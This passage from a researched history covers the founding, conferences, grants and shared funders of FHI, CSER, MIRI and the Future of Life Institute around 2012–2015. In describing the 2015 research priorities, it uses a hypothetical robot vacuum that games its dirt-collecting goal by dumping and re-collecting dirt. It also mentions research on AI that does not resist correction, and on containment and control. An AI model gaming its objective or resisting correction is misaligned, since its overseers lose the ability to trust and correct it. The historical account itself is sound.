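After the move he led CSER's major research projects until 2020 and was its acting director from 2021 to 2023, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He also helped develop the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10m, ten-year AI research centre that grew out of CSER and launched in 2016. It is based in Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the two Cambridge centres on the risks and governance of advanced AI.

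### Did Oxford help to found CSER in 2012?

FHI's final report does not establish that the Oxford programme helped found CSER, though it is easy to read that way. Sandberg writes that CSER started in 2012 and, in the next sentence, that Ó hÉigeartaigh was "instrumental in making it real", which can suggest that he helped from the beginning. But Sandberg does not date Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, and the praise fits 2013 to 2015 much better.

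Hebden writes that CSER brought him on board in November 2012. His own comment from that month is better evidence, because he wrote it more than two years before Hebden's article and had no obvious reason to play down his role. Hebden may have been thinking of Price's first approach to FHI, which came after the launch that month.

Bostrom's involvement, which had begun by the spring of 2012, is the best evidence that Oxford contributed to CSER before its launch. His name probably helped persuade people already interested in existential risk that the centre was worth supporting. But there is no sign that he helped plan it, raise its first money or bring the founders together.

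FHI also claimed a broader influence. When Beckstead asked about its main achievements, Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that FHI had helped to make existential risk a more legitimate subject, which had led to new centres at Cambridge and MIT. FHI certainly helped to develop the subject, but its influence on the decision to found CSER is harder to show. Price became interested through Tallinn, and Rees had been concerned about such dangers long before FHI existed. *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), written by the centre's staff, traces Rees's interest to his student days, when he took part in Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

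Oxford has a much better claim to have helped build CSER after 2012. In April 2014 the founders all had other full-time jobs, and the only other regular help was a small part of one administrator's time. Without Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founders would have had to find another manager or do far more of the work themselves, and CSER would probably have taken longer to hire researchers. In this sense, people who call him a founder have a point. CRASSH credits him with leading CSER "from concept to physical centre", but the concept already existed when he arrived.

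The programme deserves some of this credit, though participants usually credited FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the programme for about his first eight months as CSER's acting manager. Its grant probably also paid Bostrom's salary. Beckstead recorded that the project funding the salary would end in August 2015, and FHI's only other large project ran until 2016. But Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote as a member of FHI when he described the grant applications and the decision to support CSER, and he did not mention the programme in his August 2013 update.

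## How did the Future of Life Institute come in, and how far did the four bodies share money and people?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started later than the other groups, but it soon brought their staff together and helped fund them. Its launch event was at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. By July 2015 its volunteers had run a major conference on AI and announced about $7m in research grants, roughly 30% of it for projects led from FHI or MIRI. Jaan Tallinn was the most direct link between the groups, because he co-founded CSER and FLI and gave money to FHI and MIRI.

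### FLI's founders

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of conference participants' biographies, the institute's five founders were Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard.

Tegmark had worked with Bostrom before, on a 2005 paper in *Nature* about the chance of a doomsday catastrophe. Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to notice if such a catastrophe had destroyed the planet. Sandberg credits the paper with showing how to correct for this and still put an upper limit on the risk.

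FLI's link to MIRI came mainly through Tallinn's donations and János Kramár, who joined FLI as a researcher and event organiser. Kramár had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2010, and he ran two workshops in MIRI's MIRIx series in Boston in 2014. The booklet mentions no earlier ties to Oxford, Cambridge or MIRI for the other three founders.

### The Puerto Rico conference

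The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first AI conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the aim as finding research that could increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The organisers wanted AI developers to talk candidly with each other and with experts in economics, law and ethics, so they kept journalists out and agreed not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

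The scientific committee had eleven members, most of them prominent AI researchers. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Tallinn had invested early in DeepMind, according to Fortune (2020). No staff from FHI, CSER or MIRI were on the committee, although one member, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, advised CSER.

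CSER was one of the sponsors. FLI thanks Tallinn, itself and CSER for "funding and organizational support", without saying who gave which. CSER (2015) mentions only organisational support in its announcement. It probably contributed little or no money, since it could not yet pay for its own researchers.

FLI's caption to the group photograph names nearly 80 people, and 13 of them came from the older groups:

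- **Oxford:** Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey, Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg and Cecilia Tilli.
- **CSER:** Huw Price, Tallinn and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.
- **MIRI:** Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Katja Grace.

The older groups therefore made up about a sixth of the meeting. They were much more prominent in the session on whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Three of the eight speakers and panellists FLI lists for that session (Bostrom, Tallinn and Yudkowsky) belonged to the groups, and two more (Shanahan and Elon Musk) were CSER advisers. Michael Osborne, who had studied automation with the programme's Carl Frey, spoke in the session on economics.

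The slides for Bostrom's talk, "The Road Ahead", are on FLI's website without a date, but the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) confirms that Bostrom gave the talk in Puerto Rico. The first slide lists Bostrom as director of the programme. The conference booklet does too, and it describes Tilli as "currently managing" the programme. Bostrom's CV gives 2014 as the end of the directorship, so either the CV is slightly wrong or the title stayed in use after the job ended. Either way, the programme was still running in January 2015.

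Bostrom showed the combined results of four surveys, which gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. On another slide, he separated MIRI's research from FHI's. MIRI's included "corrigibility", or designing an AI that does not resist correction, while FHI's included ways to contain an AI and systems that only answer questions. He listed FHI, MIRI, CSER and FLI among the field's needs for the next two years, along with possible new groups at Berkeley and at MIT or Harvard. He evidently regarded the four as parts of one effort, with FLI supporting individual researchers and events.

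### Dewey and the research priorities

Dewey's main contribution to FLI was a document on what AI researchers should study, which he wrote with Russell and Tegmark, drawing on suggestions from people at the conference. FLI published it in January 2015 with an open letter supporting it. The School called Dewey one of the "principal authors" and the programme's Alexander Tamas Research Fellow, which confirms that he held the post advertised in 2012. However, the 2016 version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), gave his affiliation as FHI.

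Much of the document concerns problems that were already familiar, such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The authors divided the technical work into four parts:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that those requirements lead to the behaviour people want.
- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
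- **Control:** letting people correct the system once it is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner shows why verification is not enough. If its designers tell it to collect as much dirt as possible, it can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. This meets the requirement perfectly, but the designers should have required a clean floor.

The authors also argued for studying AI that might surpass people at most mental tasks, though they did not claim that such AI was likely soon. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is improbable. One of their long-term problems was how to verify a system that repeatedly modifies itself. An AI might try to prove that its successor is safe, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a powerful formal system from proving in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable.

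This was close to MIRI's own mathematical work. Muehlhauser told MIRI's supporters in the *February 2015 Newsletter* (2015) that the letter cited several of MIRI's papers. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the early signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and CSER's three founders, as well as Russell, Norvig and the president of the main American AI association. MIRI had tried for years to interest researchers like these last three, and they were now endorsing a document that included MIRI's research problems.

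Dewey's influence on FLI's grants was indirect. FLI published the priorities alongside its call for proposals, and MIRI referred to them in its successful application. There is no sign that he ran the competition or helped choose the winners.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

Musk announced a $10m gift to FLI in mid-January 2015. He said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers had said that safety was important. FLI planned to spend about $6m in a first round and received nearly 300 applications.

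According to Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, FLI had to pay out exactly $2m in each of three years as a condition of the gift. Most applicants wanted roughly equal yearly sums, so any project shorter than three years would leave some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy thought there were more good proposals than FLI could afford, and added $1,186,000. It also persuaded many applicants to lengthen their projects.

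On 1 July FLI announced 37 projects. The awards to Bostrom and MIRI, and to two outside researchers who would work with MIRI, were:

| Lead | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, FHI | Joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| MIRI | Workshops and research on its technical agenda | $250,000 |
| MIRI | AI Impacts, Grace's project on the future of AI | $49,310 |
| Owain Evans, FHI, with MIRI | Learning people's preferences from their imperfect choices | $227,212 |
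| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge, with MIRI | Self-reference in a program for checking proofs | $36,750 |

The first figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and the others from MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015). FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt also received a grant to model how funders should divide money between near-term and long-term safety research. Sandberg puts FHI's total at $1.8m.

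Bostrom's centre received the largest grant, about a fifth of the round. The proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, argued that governments had often made policy for dangerous technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after those technologies were in use. It said that safety measures for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to start before superintelligence was feasible. In December 2015, CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* named Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh as the leaders of the new Strategic AI Research Centre. Sandberg dates that centre's start to 2016.

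After their failed applications in 2013, the two universities had won a large grant together. It was worth about £1m, nearly as much as the School's £1.2m grant to the programme, which ended that year, but Oxford had to share it. The new centre continued one of the programme's main subjects, but the universities announced it as a project of FHI and CSER. Tilli, who had been managing the programme six months earlier, commented on the award as a member of FHI.

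Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, MIRI's staff concluded that money for the field would become easier to find, and they began preparing to expand.

### Shared people and donors

By the end of 2015, several people had connections to three or all four of the groups:

| Person | Oxford | MIRI | CSER | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Donor to FHI | Donor | Co-founder and donor | Co-founder |
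| Bostrom | Director of FHI and the programme | Co-author with staff | Probable adviser | Conference speaker and grant holder |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Manager at the programme and FHI | Co-author with staff | Executive director | Joint leader of a centre it funded |
| Dewey | Programme's research fellow | Former research associate | None known | Co-author of its research priorities |
| Musk | Donor through FLI | Donor through FLI | Adviser and donor through FLI | Main donor to its grants |

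Tallinn is the only person known to have helped fund all four bodies before Musk's gift. But there is no sign that he gave money to the programme separately from FHI, and Sandberg does not name the programme's private donor.

Tallinn has remained an important donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose projects meant to protect humanity's future, began in 2019 with about $2m that came originally from Tallinn. It estimated that its 2026 round would distribute $20m to $40m.

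Some staff also went to work for a funder, Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser left MIRI to join it in 2015. Dewey was in charge of its work on AI risk by the time of a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Open Philanthropy later had him assess a $100,000 grant to FLI, whose research priorities he had helped to write.

### Were the groups too dependent on each other?

When the same people advise, staff and fund several organisations, their good opinion of one another is weak evidence that the work is good. They may also overlook outsiders with better ideas. A LessWrong reader raised this concern about CSER in 2012, and the 2015 grants strengthened it.

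Open Philanthropy's account of those grants contains the most detailed criticism. FLI was asking it for money while helping it to judge the proposals, so FLI had reason to present them favourably. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's information had suggested. FLI also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long application hardly worthwhile for some. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly for this reason. Deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, a serious gap because it was already central to AI research.

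Even so, Open Philanthropy was pleased with the selection panel, which it thought had judged proposals on quality without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety groups. About 70% of the money went to projects led from outside FHI and MIRI, which is consistent with this view. But Open Philanthropy was not a disinterested judge, because it had helped fund the round, its representatives had attended the panel's final meeting, and FLI's staff reviewed its account before publication.

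Shared funders could still criticise the groups they supported. Open Philanthropy later had reviewers examine five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best from 2015 and 2016. It gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. A sceptic could fairly reply that few groups without MIRI's connections would have got the money after such a review.

In 2013 a LessWrong reader complained that CSER's organisers were seeking grants when they could give their own money or time. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Price and Rees were not rich enough to pay for a research centre, and that Tallinn was already supporting MIRI, FHI and other organisations. He added that a centre with outside money, especially from respected academic funders, would probably look more reputable than one funded mainly by its organisers. The reader also thought that Bostrom had done important work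 without visible funding, but Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that the Oxford Martin School had paid for it.

However, relying on academic money had led FHI's staff to take on less relevant work to pay the bills. Private donors could let researchers choose their own questions, but could not provide the same outside check on whether those questions were worth asking.

On Sandberg's figures, the School provided most of FHI's money up to 2016, so dependence on a few private donors was mostly a later problem at Oxford. CSER found the established backers that Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted, first the Templeton foundation and then, for the AI centre that grew out of CSER, the Leverhulme Trust. FHI's most important funder instead became Open Philanthropy, which gave it £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018, more than three times everything FHI had raised from the School, Amlin and private donors by 2016.
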